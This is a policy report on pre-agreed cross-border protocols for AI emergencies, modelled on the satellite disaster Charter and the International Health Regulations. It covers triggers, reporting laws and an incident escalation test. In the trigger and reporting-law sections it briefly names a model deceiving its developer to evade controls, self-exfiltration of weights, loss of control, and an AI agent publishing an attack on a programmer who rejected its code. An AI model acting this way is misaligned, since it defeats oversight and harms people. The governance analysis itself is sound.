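# Pre-agreed emergency protocols for sharing AI incident information and defensive AI capabilities across borders

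## How the satellite disaster charter turns a request into maps

Under the International Charter Space and Major Disasters (the Charter), space agencies have agreed in advance to point their satellites at disaster areas and give away the images. The idea came out of UNISPACE III, a United Nations conference on outer space in July 1999. Many agencies were flying Earth-observation satellites by then, but they rarely pooled the data for disaster relief, according to the Charter's 25th-anniversary notice (International Charter, 2025). The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, proposed the agreement. Canada signed in October 2000 (Canadian Space Agency, *A Global Response to Disasters*, 2025), and operations began on 1 November 2000.

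Seventeen agencies and satellite operators now belong to the Charter, the same number as in 2018. They include agencies from the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan. The members exclude wars from their work, and *25 years of the Disasters Charter* (2025), a blog report of a talk by CNES and one of its mapping partners, says this apolitical approach is why rivals can share images. The Charter is also a possible model for AI emergencies, in which an AI failure or an attack using AI threatens severe harm across borders. Governments and companies would then need to share information about what went wrong, and some countries would need to borrow AI models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The Charter is useful to anyone designing such an arrangement because its procedure has run a thousand times and its members publish figures on how well it runs.

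### The operating loop

To activate the Charter for a particular disaster, an authorized user first makes a phone call and also files a User Request Form. Authorized users are organizations that have registered in advance, usually national disaster agencies. The International Charter's *Register as an Authorized User* lists the form's basic contents: when the disaster struck, the affected area in latitude and longitude, the type of hazard and a contact person. The US Geological Survey (USGS) can file requests for American and foreign agencies. USGS's *Activation Process* also allows for an expected date of onset, so an agency can request help before a storm makes landfall.

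The call and the form go to the on-duty operator, who is available around the clock. The International Charter's *Charter Activation Process* requires the operator to verify the caller's identity and check that the form is filled in correctly, neither of which takes any knowledge of satellites.

The form then passes to the emergency on-call officer, who is also on duty day and night. The officer works out which satellites can photograph the area soonest with a suitable sensor, drafts a plan and sends an order to each agency whose satellites appear in it. Nine members fill this post in weekly turns. According to the International Charter's *Annual Report 2024*, 15 of that year's activations came during the Argentine agency's turns, 13 during Russia's, 8 during China's and 4 during ESA's. So in some weeks a Russian or Chinese officer decides which images to request from American and European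 agencies.

Each member has an order desk, the office that programs its satellites. When an order comes in, the member supplies new images of the damaged area and archive images of the same ground before the disaster, since damage is often visible only by comparison. Most of the images go to COS-2, a web platform that ESA built and runs for all the members, and then to the Charter Mapper, a tool that lets analysts view and process them in a browser. But India's agency delivered 241 datasets in 2024 by separate file transfer, and the Mapper could not read the output of about a dozen satellites, including several Chinese ones. COS-2 notified the Mapper of roughly 24,000 images that year, and about nine in ten of them ended up ready for use.

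A project manager runs the rest of the activation. The Charter's executive secretariat, which handles day-to-day business for the members, assigns a manager for each activation, either from a member agency or from an outside body for which a member takes responsibility. In 2024, managers came from 36 organizations, including universities and geological surveys. UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre, provided the manager 25 times. The manager receives the images and the user's requests, orders more images if the first ones are inadequate, coordinates the map-makers and passes on their maps. After the activation closes, typically within one to four weeks, the manager collects feedback and writes a report.

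Value-added providers, or value adders, make the maps. Raw satellite images are of little use to a fire brigade, so value adders mark the collapsed buildings, the impassable roads and the edge of the flood. *25 years of the Disasters Charter* reports that human interpreters do most of this work, while algorithms trace some of the flood outlines. The members' mandate covers only the free supply of images, but members and volunteers also make maps for the vast majority of activations. The finished map goes to the end user, which may be the authorized user or another organization for which the authorized user made the request.

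### One activation: the Noto earthquake

A magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Japan's Noto peninsula at 4:10 p.m. on 1 January 2024. The next day the Asian Disaster Reduction Centre, which can file requests for users of the regional satellite network Sentinel Asia, asked the International Charter for help. The Charter's *Earthquake in Japan* (2024) lists this as activation 857. Masahiko Nagai of Yamaguchi University became project manager. The Charter's *Charter activation for Noto earthquake in Japan* (2024) reports that thirteen value adders took part, all from a network of Japanese universities and public institutions that usually responds to large disasters in the country. They had 353 optical and radar data products from 18 satellites to work with.

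The maps that the Charter later chose as examples all used images from the American company Maxar's GeoEye-1 satellite. Yamaguchi University used an image from 2 January, the day of the activation, to outline the landslides at Mauramachi. The Hiroshima Institute of Technology did the same for Suzu. Chiba University compared an image of Wajima with one from before the earthquake and marked the area burnt in the fire that followed. The Charter's account on X posted a first map, of landslides at Wajima, on 4 January. The image was therefore available within about a day of the earthquake and the map about two days later, although Japanese responders may have received the map some hours before it was posted.

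In Noto, the requester's network, the manager and the map-makers were all close to the disaster, and other countries mostly supplied imagery. The response to the flood in southern Brazil that April was similar. Brazil's national disaster centre made the request, and a manager from the country's geological survey coordinated the work. The International Charter's *Flood in Brazil* (2024) lists 22 value adders, the organisations that turn imagery into maps. Most were Brazilian, with some help from American, European and Mexican bodies. The Charter counted 1,002 images from US commercial satellites for that flood. Countries without as many analysts of their own depend more on UNOSAT. An AI version of the charter would probably also help some countries more than others, because an incident report or a borrowed model is most useful to a country whose own engineers know the damaged systems.

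### What the members promise to supply

Members of the charter make only a limited formal commitment. Under the International Charter's *Text of the Charter* (2000), they cooperate voluntarily and exchange no funds. Article IV commits them to their "best endeavours", so they must try to help but don't have to guarantee a result. Members therefore don't have to expand their resources or take on additional costs, according to the International Charter's *Guidelines and information for entities applying for Charter Membership* (2016). The end user pays nothing, and the requesting side in turn accepts limits on use and promises not to sue.

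The same guidelines are firmer about priority. Charter requests come before everything else in each member's satellite schedule except the health and safety of the member's own space facilities. Applicants for membership must also say whether they can take orders three or four times a month and deliver within hours or a few days. Members therefore promise priority, but not a number of images or a deadline. A public agency gives up little by promising this, since its satellite is already in orbit and would otherwise have photographed something else. A company that runs an AI model could make a comparable promise about its computing capacity, but it would have to turn away paying customers to keep it.

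Much of the speed depends on the preparation set out in Article IV. Members keep a current list of their satellites, with the orbit, operating condition and programming procedure of each, and as far as possible they also list other operators' satellites that could help. They study recent crises together, and the secretariat uses these studies to write a scenario for each type of disaster, specifying how members will coordinate and what they will supply. Once the Board, on which every member has a seat, approves the scenarios, they form the basis for action in a real crisis.

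Separate scenarios are needed because different disasters call for different sensors. Radar works at night and through cloud, and standing water shows up in its images as a smooth dark area that software can outline with good accuracy. Radar does poorly with flash floods because the water rises and drains away before a satellite passes. To assess damaged buildings, analysts want optical images that show details 30 to 50 centimetres across. These images cover little ground, so the requester has to say precisely which places are worst hit. With a scenario to hand, the on-call officer does not have to work all this out during an emergency.

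The secretariat regularly reviews the scenarios with advice from on-call officers and project managers, and has worked on new ones, including some for explosions. Experience since 2022 has shown that members can send too many images. The International Charter calls coarse images "essentially useless" for finding small objects, and map-makers lose time sorting through them. People sharing AI incident information could have the same problem with logs and technical reports.

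Private companies also contribute images, and in 2024 they included Maxar, Planet, BlackSky, Satellogic and the radar company Iceye. The International Charter (2024) explained in its October newsletter that a company that wants to join describes its satellites and readiness and submits sample data, which the Charter evaluates for quality and compatibility before approval. US commercial satellites supplied 57 per cent of the year's images (16,269 of 28,359) and contributed to 67 of the 85 activations. Image counts are a crude measure, because one satellite's picture may cover a hundred times as much ground as another's and value adders leave many pictures unused. Even so, an agreement among government agencies now relies heavily on private operators that are not parties to it. This is one of the Charter's more useful precedents for AI, because the strongest AI models also belong to private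 companies.

### How fast, and how much of the need

Demand for the Charter has grown quickly, from 51 activations in 2022 to 63 in 2023 and 85 in 2024. The 2024 activations covered 52 countries and brought the total since 2000 to 941. The 1,000th activation came on 3 November 2025, after an earthquake near Mazar-e Sharif in Afghanistan. By then there had been 59 activations in 2025, nine fewer than in the same period of 2024. The 2024 figures are the latest that include any detail on performance.

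In 2024, EM-DAT, a disaster database at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, recorded 550 natural disasters of the kinds the Charter handles. Charter activations covered 53 of them, just under a tenth. Users evidently save the Charter for severe cases, since activations covered 17 of the 50 deadliest disasters, and those 17 account for about half of all the deaths. (One passage of the annual report gives 22 instead of 17, but its event-by-event list supports the lower figure.)

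The Charter was not activated for two of the ten deadliest disasters, floods that killed 395 people in Niger and 368 in Pakistan, although both countries had an authorized user who could have requested it. Responders there may still have had satellite maps, because regional services handle many disasters by themselves. Sentinel Asia, for example, took on 88 disasters in 2024 and escalated only 16 of them to the Charter. But an arrangement that depends on requests will miss some large emergencies, however good its satellites are.

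On speed the published figures disagree. The Canadian Space Agency reports that in 90 per cent of activations the first image taken after the event arrived within two hours. The statement seems to concern 2023, since it stands beside that year's total of 63 activations. The International Charter's own monitoring for 2024 gives a much slower picture:

| Stage | Timing in 2024 |
|---|---|
| On-call officer acknowledges the request | 3 minutes at best, 4.1 hours at worst |
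| All orders sent to the order desks | About 2 hours after the call, on average |
| First image taken after the disaster | Within 6 hours in 13 activations, within a day in 15 more |
| First finished map | Within a day in 10 activations; most often within 4 days |
| Project manager's report | Due after 45 days, often late |

Only a third of the 85 activations, then, had a post-disaster image on record within a day. 2023 is unlikely to have been that much faster, because the members describe the 2024 timing of these images as an improvement. Their figures give two hours as the average time for handling a call, and the Canadian number may have been confused with that step. It may also reflect old pictures, since COS-2 automatically fetches archive scenes from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, and these were the first images to arrive in 77 of the 85 activations. Either way, two hours is a fair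 figure for sending out the orders, but not for delivering new images.

If anything, the times for finished maps understate the delay, because project managers often leave the upload time blank. Outsiders can roughly check the delays using dates on the Charter's X account. The first map appeared the day after activation for the Kenyan flood of April 2024, a week after for a flood in Colombia in May, and eight days after for one in Russia's Orenburg region.

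Most of the delay thus comes after the officer has sent the orders. A satellite has to pass overhead, and the members see a gap of six to twelve hours before images start to arrive. People then have to interpret the images. Cloud can add to the delay. After cyclone Chido hit the French island of Mayotte in December 2024, bad weather stretched the mapping of the whole island to a week. The early steps went seriously wrong only twice in the year. During an oil spill off Trinidad and Tobago, the authorized user had marked out a very large area and then did not answer the phone. During a flood in Colombia that November, COS-2 failed to produce the order form for one satellite.

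The charter's first step carries over to AI, because a few people on a rota can verify a stranger's request and place orders with agencies in several countries in about two hours. The later waits for a satellite to pass overhead and for clear sky don't apply to AI incident information. Two hours is fast for a flood, but an automated attack can move through networks in minutes, so an AI arrangement would have to shorten even this first step.

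### Use and effect on the ground

None of these figures measures lives saved. Speed is also an imperfect guide to usefulness, because an early map may not affect any decision and a late one can still guide road repairs. In feedback that members collected in 2024, 44 per cent of end users said the Charter's contribution greatly exceeded their expectations, 30 per cent that it exceeded them and 26 per cent that it matched them. Nobody chose the two lower ratings. Users reported using the maps for planning (32 per cent), communication (30), documentation (24) and lessons or training (12), with the remaining 2 per cent reported as unused.

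The satisfaction scores are weak evidence, because the members run the survey and the respondents have just received a free service that they may want again. The percentages are given without the number of replies, and the survey leaves out people in disasters for which nobody made a request. The answers about use are more informative. Documentation, lessons and training make up more than a third of them, and most of that work can wait until the urgent decisions are over. This is consistent with the time needed for a first map, which is most often up to four days.

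Particular cases offer better evidence, though it comes from people inside the system. One team in 2024 aimed for at least one map a day in the first weeks of a fire and sent some by WhatsApp to support three groups of firefighters. In the International Charter's *The Role of Charter Project Managers*, Simon Plank of the German Aerospace Center says rescue teams use maps to see which roads and bridges are still intact. Jakrapong Tawala of UNOSAT recalls that when storms hit the Philippines in late 2024, radar tracked the floodwater under heavy cloud and optical images showed the damaged buildings. Users also complained, mostly about file formats, licensing steps and too little training.

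A count of maps would miss some of the benefits. In the 1,000th activation, satellite images of the Afghan earthquake area showed little damage, and the International Charter argued that such a result is also valuable. That seems right, since a rescue team that knows a district is still standing can go elsewhere. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing what responders did in similar disasters with and without the images. In the charter's 25 years of operation, no independent evaluator appears to have done such a study.

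## What counts as an emergency: triggers and thresholds

The Charter's operators can send out orders within about two hours partly because the caller, rather than the operators, decides whether a disaster is bad enough. For disease outbreaks, by contrast, government officials use a written test under the International Health Regulations to determine whether they must notify the World Health Organization (WHO).

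Either method can serve as a trigger, the condition that activates a pre-agreed emergency arrangement. AI makes both harder to use. A developer's engineers may be the first to notice that something has gone wrong but may not be able to see who was harmed, and the affected countries may not know that an AI model was involved.

### Taking the requester's word

The founding text of the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, the *Charter On Cooperation To Achieve The Coordinated Use Of Space Facilities* (2000), defines a disaster as a "situation of great distress" in which people die or property suffers large-scale damage. The cause must be a natural phenomenon or a technological accident, such as a spill of oil or of toxic or radioactive material. The definition sets no minimum death toll or cost.

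A "crisis" is broader than a disaster because it includes the period immediately before one, if warning or rescue work is already under way. Article 4.4 lets members plan their satellites' availability based on an alert. Under Article 4.3, a crisis exists "primarily" where an affected country and at least one associated body say it does. Associated bodies are mainly the rescue, civil protection, defence and security services of the members' own countries. The secretariat has some room for judgement, because it acts once it has itself "identified a crisis situation", and members may also step in on their own initiative. But all four activation routes members have used since 2010 start with a request.

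The members do exclude war. They also exclude droughts and other disasters that build up slowly, reasoning that other satellite services can follow these without a rapid response. Man-made disasters are covered, but they accounted for only six of the 85 activations in 2024, and all six were oil spills.

The International Charter received 89 requests that year. Two concerned the same storm, which hit Mozambique and then Malawi, and the members merged them into one activation. Users withdrew three others: a duplicate request about flooding in Bolivia, a request made by mistake, and one about a storm that had been heading for the Dominican Republic but changed course. All the other requests became activations, so the members do not seem to have refused any.

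A record of two mistakes in 89 suggests that trained, pre-registered requesters seldom raise false alarms. Their job is easy in one respect, since it's hard to miss a flood or to think one is happening when it isn't. A mistaken activation also does little harm beyond producing some unneeded pictures. The method fails when nobody requests help, as happened with the deadly floods in Niger and Pakistan. That would be a greater danger with AI, because a country can't ask for help with an attack it hasn't noticed, and a company that has noticed one may prefer to keep quiet.

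The definition would also need rewriting, because a deliberate attack using an AI model is not a technological accident, and the theft of a model may not cause any deaths for months.

### Testing the event: the health regulations

The International Health Regulations, as WHO's member states adopted them in 2005, make the country where an outbreak occurs responsible for reporting it. Each country runs a national focal point, an office that can reach WHO at any hour. After receiving reports of an urgent event, national authorities have 48 hours to assess it using a decision chart in Annex 2.

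The chart begins with four diseases that a country must report to WHO after a single case, however mild the outbreak looks: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS and human influenza from a new subtype. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls this the clearest precedent for a trigger that depends only on the type of incident.

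For everything else, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If a country answers yes to any two of the four questions, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Countries must always apply the questions to cholera, yellow fever, Ebola and a few other diseases, and to any unknown illness that looks as if it might matter abroad. Suppose a hospital reports six severe cases of pneumonia that no laboratory can explain. The illness is serious and unexpected, so the country must notify WHO even though the cause is unknown and nobody abroad is ill.

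Notifying WHO of a health event does not automatically lead to a declaration of a public health emergency of international concern. The Director-General makes that decision separately after hearing from a committee of experts, and declared eight such emergencies between 2009 and 2024. Countries can therefore report early without setting off a worldwide response. They still have a reason to delay, because other governments may close their borders to travellers or goods as soon as they hear of a possible outbreak. The regulations partly address this by letting WHO use unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

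Much of this would transfer to AI. The questions are about what an event could do, so officials can answer them in the first hours, before they know how much harm it has done. It is harder to find an equivalent of the hospital, because doctors see patients in every country, while only a handful of companies hold the logs that show what their models have been doing.

### An eight-step test for AI incidents

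The most detailed attempt to write such a test for AI is the one by Gomez and colleagues, a team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society. A shorter companion, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, has appeared on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. The test gives one of three results. "Escalate" means that countries mobilise together, "alert" means that they share information or lend expertise, and "discard" means that no international action follows. Assessors work through the criteria in order:

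1. **Cause.** Was AI part of the chain of events? Assessors also rate their confidence as high, medium or low. With low confidence they keep the incident in the process and go on investigating.
2. **Scope.** Does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as defence? The written framework excludes none.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with containment unconfirmed? Has the developer lost its confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? One yes means escalate.
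4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assessors add up the harm from the whole group.
5. **Severity.** Has any category of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. **Spread.** Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it crossing borders in a way that is irreversible or that needs action abroad to stop it? Escalate. If it is crossing borders but neither of these holds, alert.
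7. **Permanence.** Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Did something almost cause harm at level 4 or 5, through a fault that other developers' systems may share? If so, alert.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. They are on the list of immediate triggers because, as with the other two items, there is little time to act, severe and permanent harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. Chatham House similarly suggests that governments agree "red lines" in advance and start preset protocols when something crosses one.

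The look-back period for the pattern criterion depends on how fast related incidents tend to come to light. Assessors look back about 30 days for faults in a shared component, which show up quickly, about 60 days for similar uses of different systems, and about 90 days for the same bad behaviour in unrelated models. A single company can reliably check only for shared components. Checking for the other patterns requires reports from several companies.

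To judge permanence, assessors estimate D, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. They make separate estimates for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technical state and restoring the state of society. In a data poisoning incident, for example, an operator can block the false articles within hours, but a model that has already learned from them may need full retraining. If the developer can't regain control of the system, D is 1 for everything after that. Nobody knows D early on, so the decision is based on the highest value that fits the first reports.

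### How ten incidents came out

Gomez and colleagues walked ten documented incidents through the criteria. Five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard.

| Incident | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries, 2025 | Escalate | Severity |
| The Grok image tool produced sexualised pictures of real people without consent, up to 6,700 an hour, 2026 | Escalate | Spread to at least 12 jurisdictions |
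| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| Russian military intelligence ran a linked set of influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread and permanence |
| Kremlin-aligned articles got into AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and permanence |
| Researchers found an open database of AI agents' access tokens at Moltbook, 2026 | Alert | Near miss |
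| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, 2026 | Alert | Near miss |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, 2025 | Discard | No confirmed AI link |
| Israeli military targeting systems, 2024 | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada, 2026 | Discard | AI not shown to be a cause |

The ricin case shows how much can depend on the opening question of whether AI was involved. Police in Gujarat made arrests, seized precursor chemicals and found evidence that the suspects had scouted targets. But the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that he had used an AI tool, so the team discarded the case. If investigators had confirmed that a model helped make the ricin, the same plot would have met an immediate trigger. The suspect's chatbot queries could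 settle whether one did, but the police and OpenAI hold them and are unlikely to share them.

Discarding this incident is hard to reconcile with the written rule. Criterion 1 keeps an incident under consideration when confidence is low and the evidence is incomplete, and "AI involvement unknown" seems to fit that description. Gomez and colleagues ask whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status. They do, because a rule that excludes a chemical weapons plot while police are still reading the suspect's messages will exclude similar plots in the future.

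The military case has a similar problem. The team rated the harm from the targeting systems at the top of the scale but discarded the case as out of scope, even though the framework excludes no field. The severity scores are also inconsistent. According to the main text, neither the Grok pictures nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category, but an appendix gives the psychological harm an aggregate score of 4. If the scale's designers can give one incident two scores, officials in different countries will probably disagree more under time pressure.

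The test covered only ten cases, which the framework's own designers chose and scored. None of the ten escalated through an immediate trigger, so the test provides the least evidence on the part that an emergency arrangement most needs. The immediate-trigger criterion, which covers stolen weights, help with weapons and loss of control, has so far worked only in hypothetical variants, such as the ricin plot with an AI link added.

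### Why rules miss incidents

The exercise was most useful for finding faults in existing rules. The long paper describes three patterns that make rules miss incidents, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* lists a fourth.

One pattern is to declare an emergency only after harm is confirmed. A developer can see that its model has leaked, or see the conversation in which it helped with a weapon, but the injuries happen elsewhere and perhaps much later. If the duty to report begins with the injury, the developer, who is best placed to give a warning, doesn't have to give one before then. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest mapping who can see what at each stage of an incident and setting the trigger at a stage that someone can observe.

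Rules also tend to treat incidents one at a time. A single fake picture might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while millions together might rate 4 or 5. California's law refers to harm from "a single incident" and has no method for adding up smaller ones.

Some legal definitions are also impossible to apply quickly. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. An engineer on a night shift can't settle whether such a breach has occurred, since a court might need months of argument to decide. The team proposes agreeing on measurable proxies beforehand.

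Applying rules for sudden events to conditions that never stop is a pattern that only the companion paper lists separately. OpenAI reported that roughly 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A model used worldwide will always have some such users in several countries, so it would meet the spread criterion every week. The paper proposes borrowing an approach from banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. The Charter's members handle drought more simply by leaving it to slower services. That may be the better precedent for an emergency arrangement, provided that a sudden jump in a chronic harm still counts as an emergency.

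### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four types:

- someone gains access to a model's weights or takes them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property
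- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause applies before anyone has been harmed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), large developers have 15 days from discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or injury sooner, to an appropriate authority. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, give that shorter limit as 24 hours. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* also provides a channel for reports from the public. State officials may pass reports on to the federal government, but the law lists no foreign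 government as a recipient.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, counted the theft of model weights as a safety incident if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident to the state.

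Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk AI systems report these incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models.

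The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) attaches specific deadlines to that phrase. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues note that companies outside the Code must prove in some other way that they meet the Act's binding duties. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's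 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code requires some incidents to be reported even if no harm has been confirmed. Its five-day category expressly includes the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the glossary defines as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. Neither passage mentions injury or damage. Gomez and colleagues are right that the AI Act and most of SB 53 require reporting only after harm is confirmed, but they overlook this item when they write that the Code's provisions on identifying risks don't feed into any duty to notify.

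A company's lawyers might still argue that it doesn't have to report a theft that caused no harm. The glossary also says that where the Act defines a term, the Act's definition prevails, and the Act defines "serious incident" by its harmful results, so a theft without them would not qualify. But the mention of stolen weights would then add almost nothing, so the more natural reading is that the company has to report. The Commission could easily confirm this in a sentence.

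Near misses do not trigger a report of their own. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and the AI Office learns about near misses mainly from background information in serious incident reports. SB 53 has no provision for them.

### Stolen weights and no known harm

Suppose a Californian developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its strongest model. Whoever has the copy can run it in secret and try to strip out its safeguards. Nobody has yet seen the copy in use. The table shows how each rule would apply to this case, treating the Charter and the health regulations as if they covered AI.

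| Rule | Result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The Charter | Nothing happens unless a country that feels threatened makes a request | None set |
| Health regulations | Notify, because the event is unusual and could spread abroad | 24 hours after assessment |
| SB 53 | No duty to report until someone is hurt | None |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Report, if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
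| EU AI Act | Not yet a serious incident | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Report to the AI Office | 5 days |
| Gomez and colleagues | Escalate, if the model is dangerous and containment unconfirmed | At once |

The developer could thus have to report the theft to the EU but not to California. SB 53 would apply if the model had copied itself out by deceiving its developer, so whether the same loss is reportable in California may depend on whether the model or a person caused it. The developer can always report voluntarily, but its lawyers may advise against it.

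Even the Code's five days are long, because in that time a thief can copy the model any number of times and move the copies to other countries. An early warning would let cloud companies look for customers trying to run the stolen model, and let other developers check whether the same intruder has been in their systems.

The strictest rule has two conditions that someone has to judge quickly. To decide whether a model is dangerous, assessors need to test what it can do without its safeguards, and nobody can run those tests during a break-in. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies, in which developers test for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Such a policy would also help assessors judge a stolen model, because the developer would know before any theft which of its models were above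 the threshold.

Containment is harder to confirm, because deleting one copy of the weights doesn't rule out others. A developer could seldom be sure of containment once the weights had left its network, so in practice the rule would mean escalating every theft of a dangerous model. That seems acceptable if such thefts are rare.

### False alarms

The case against early triggers is that they will often be wrong. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and reduce trust in the process, while waiting can let avoidable harm spread. Mistakes would also do more harm than they do under the Charter. A false report that a widely used model has been compromised might lead hospitals and banks to switch it off, and a true but premature report could reveal a weakness to attackers before anyone has fixed it.

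The usual solution is an intermediate level, the alert, which passes on information or offers expertise without mobilising anybody, so a mistaken one should do less damage. An alert would have suited the Moltbook case. The researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found around 1.5 million access tokens, but the company closed the hole within hours and no abuse came to light. Other companies running AI agents needed to hear about the flaw, but governments had no reason to convene. If someone had used the tokens to move money, the team would have escalated.

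As Gomez and colleagues designed it, though, the alert level doesn't do much about false alarms. Assessors assign it to incidents whose harm was limited or narrowly avoided, after they have accepted that AI was a cause. The framework has no outcome for an incident that would be grave if true but may not be true. The ricin plot was one such incident, and it was discarded. A theft of model weights would often be another in the first hours, when a developer sees strange traffic leaving its servers and can't yet tell what was in it.

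Alerts also have drawbacks. If they arrive daily, the people on duty will stop reading them closely, and an official afraid of overreacting can send an alert instead of escalating when the facts call for it. Public health offers only modest support for a middle level. Governments discussed an "early action alert" while negotiating the 2024 amendments to the health regulations, but left it out and instead added a higher level, the pandemic emergency.

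Public health has successfully separated notifying others of a possible emergency from declaring one. A country notifies WHO of a suspected emergency within a day, and someone else decides later whether the world should mobilise. An AI arrangement could similarly require a short notice within hours of any suspected immediate trigger, stating how confident the sender is. The Charter's members also let a requester withdraw a call without penalty, which would be useful here. The notice about the strange traffic could then lapse after a day or two unless the developer renewed it.

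## Who may ask for help and who may receive it

A flooded town can't ask the space agencies for help directly. Only authorized users can, and the Charter's members decide which organizations qualify. At first the members favoured organizations from their own countries. The list of authorized users now covers about half the world's countries, and the rest can ask through somebody else.

### Four routes to activation

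Requests have come in by four routes since 2010. The International Charter gives these figures for 2024:

| Who asks | Activations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An authorized user, for its own country | 41 | 48% |
| An authorized user, for another country | 2 | 2% |
| A United Nations body | 26 | 31% |
| The Asian Disaster Reduction Centre, for members of Sentinel Asia | 16 | 19% |

New Zealand made both requests on behalf of other countries, one for Samoa and one for Papua New Guinea. Such requests were the most common route in 2007, with 18 of 45 activations, but they have dwindled as more countries have gained their own user.

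Two UN bodies may ask for help: the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) and UNOSAT, which is part of the UN's training and research institute, UNITAR. In 2024, UNOSAT triggered 22 activations, about 26 per cent of the total, and UNOOSA triggered three, although the annual report's own list shows 23 for UNOSAT. UNOSAT usually asks on behalf of a UN agency working in the affected country, most often the humanitarian coordination office, OCHA.

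At least eight of the 26 UN requests were also for countries that had an authorized user and could have asked for themselves, including Kenya, Nigeria, Colombia and Guatemala. So a second requester can step in when the national office is slow or overwhelmed, or when foreign relief workers need maps the office hasn't ordered.

The Asian Disaster Reduction Centre has been able to make requests to the Charter since 2009. It acts for the Sentinel Asia network, which had 108 member organizations from 30 countries and regions by the end of 2024. Some countries in the network could go to the Charter directly but still use the regional route because the network supplies project managers and map-makers. Japan, whose space agency belongs to the Charter, used the regional route after the Noto earthquake.

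### How the list of users grew

The International Charter's founding text of 2000 let the emergency and security services of members' countries ask for help. Any other country could approach the secretariat, but it had to find one of those services as a partner before the members would act. This presumably put governments with few ties to spacefaring nations at a disadvantage.

On 19 September 2012 the International Charter's members announced a principle called Universal Access, according to UN-SPIDER's *International Charter Space and Major Disasters*. (UN-SPIDER is the UNOOSA programme that helps countries use satellite data in disasters.) The principle allowed any national disaster management authority to register, even if its country had no satellite. The International Charter (2016) counted 58 authorized users from 51 countries in March 2016. The Charter's *Global Reach* reports 107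 users from 96 countries by September 2025, and the newer countries included Cuba, Somalia, Kazakhstan and Zambia.

To register, an organization must have a national mandate to coordinate emergency response, or act for the body that has it. It must be able to download and use maps, and make and follow up requests in English. It sends a form and a cover letter to the secretariat, the members may ask for more information, and the Board approves the application by official letter. The new user then signs a document setting out procedures and contacts, which saves time in an emergency, according to the International Charter. Its staff also attend a training session and complete a simulated activation.

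Applying takes little paperwork, but many disaster agencies lack people who can work with satellite data. UN-SPIDER therefore sends advisory missions to assess a country's technical and institutional capacity before it applies, and has helped about 25 national authorities to join. Training continues after a country joins. The International Charter's *Strengthening Global Disaster Response* describes a February 2026 course in Nairobi for 59 people from eight African countries.

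Roughly half the world's countries still have no direct access, including some that need it often. Bangladesh had three activations in 2024 and Mozambique two, all through UNOSAT. The members' goal is an authorized user in every country, according to the International Charter's *Voices from the Ground*. At the past decade's pace of about five countries a year, reaching that goal would take about another twenty years.

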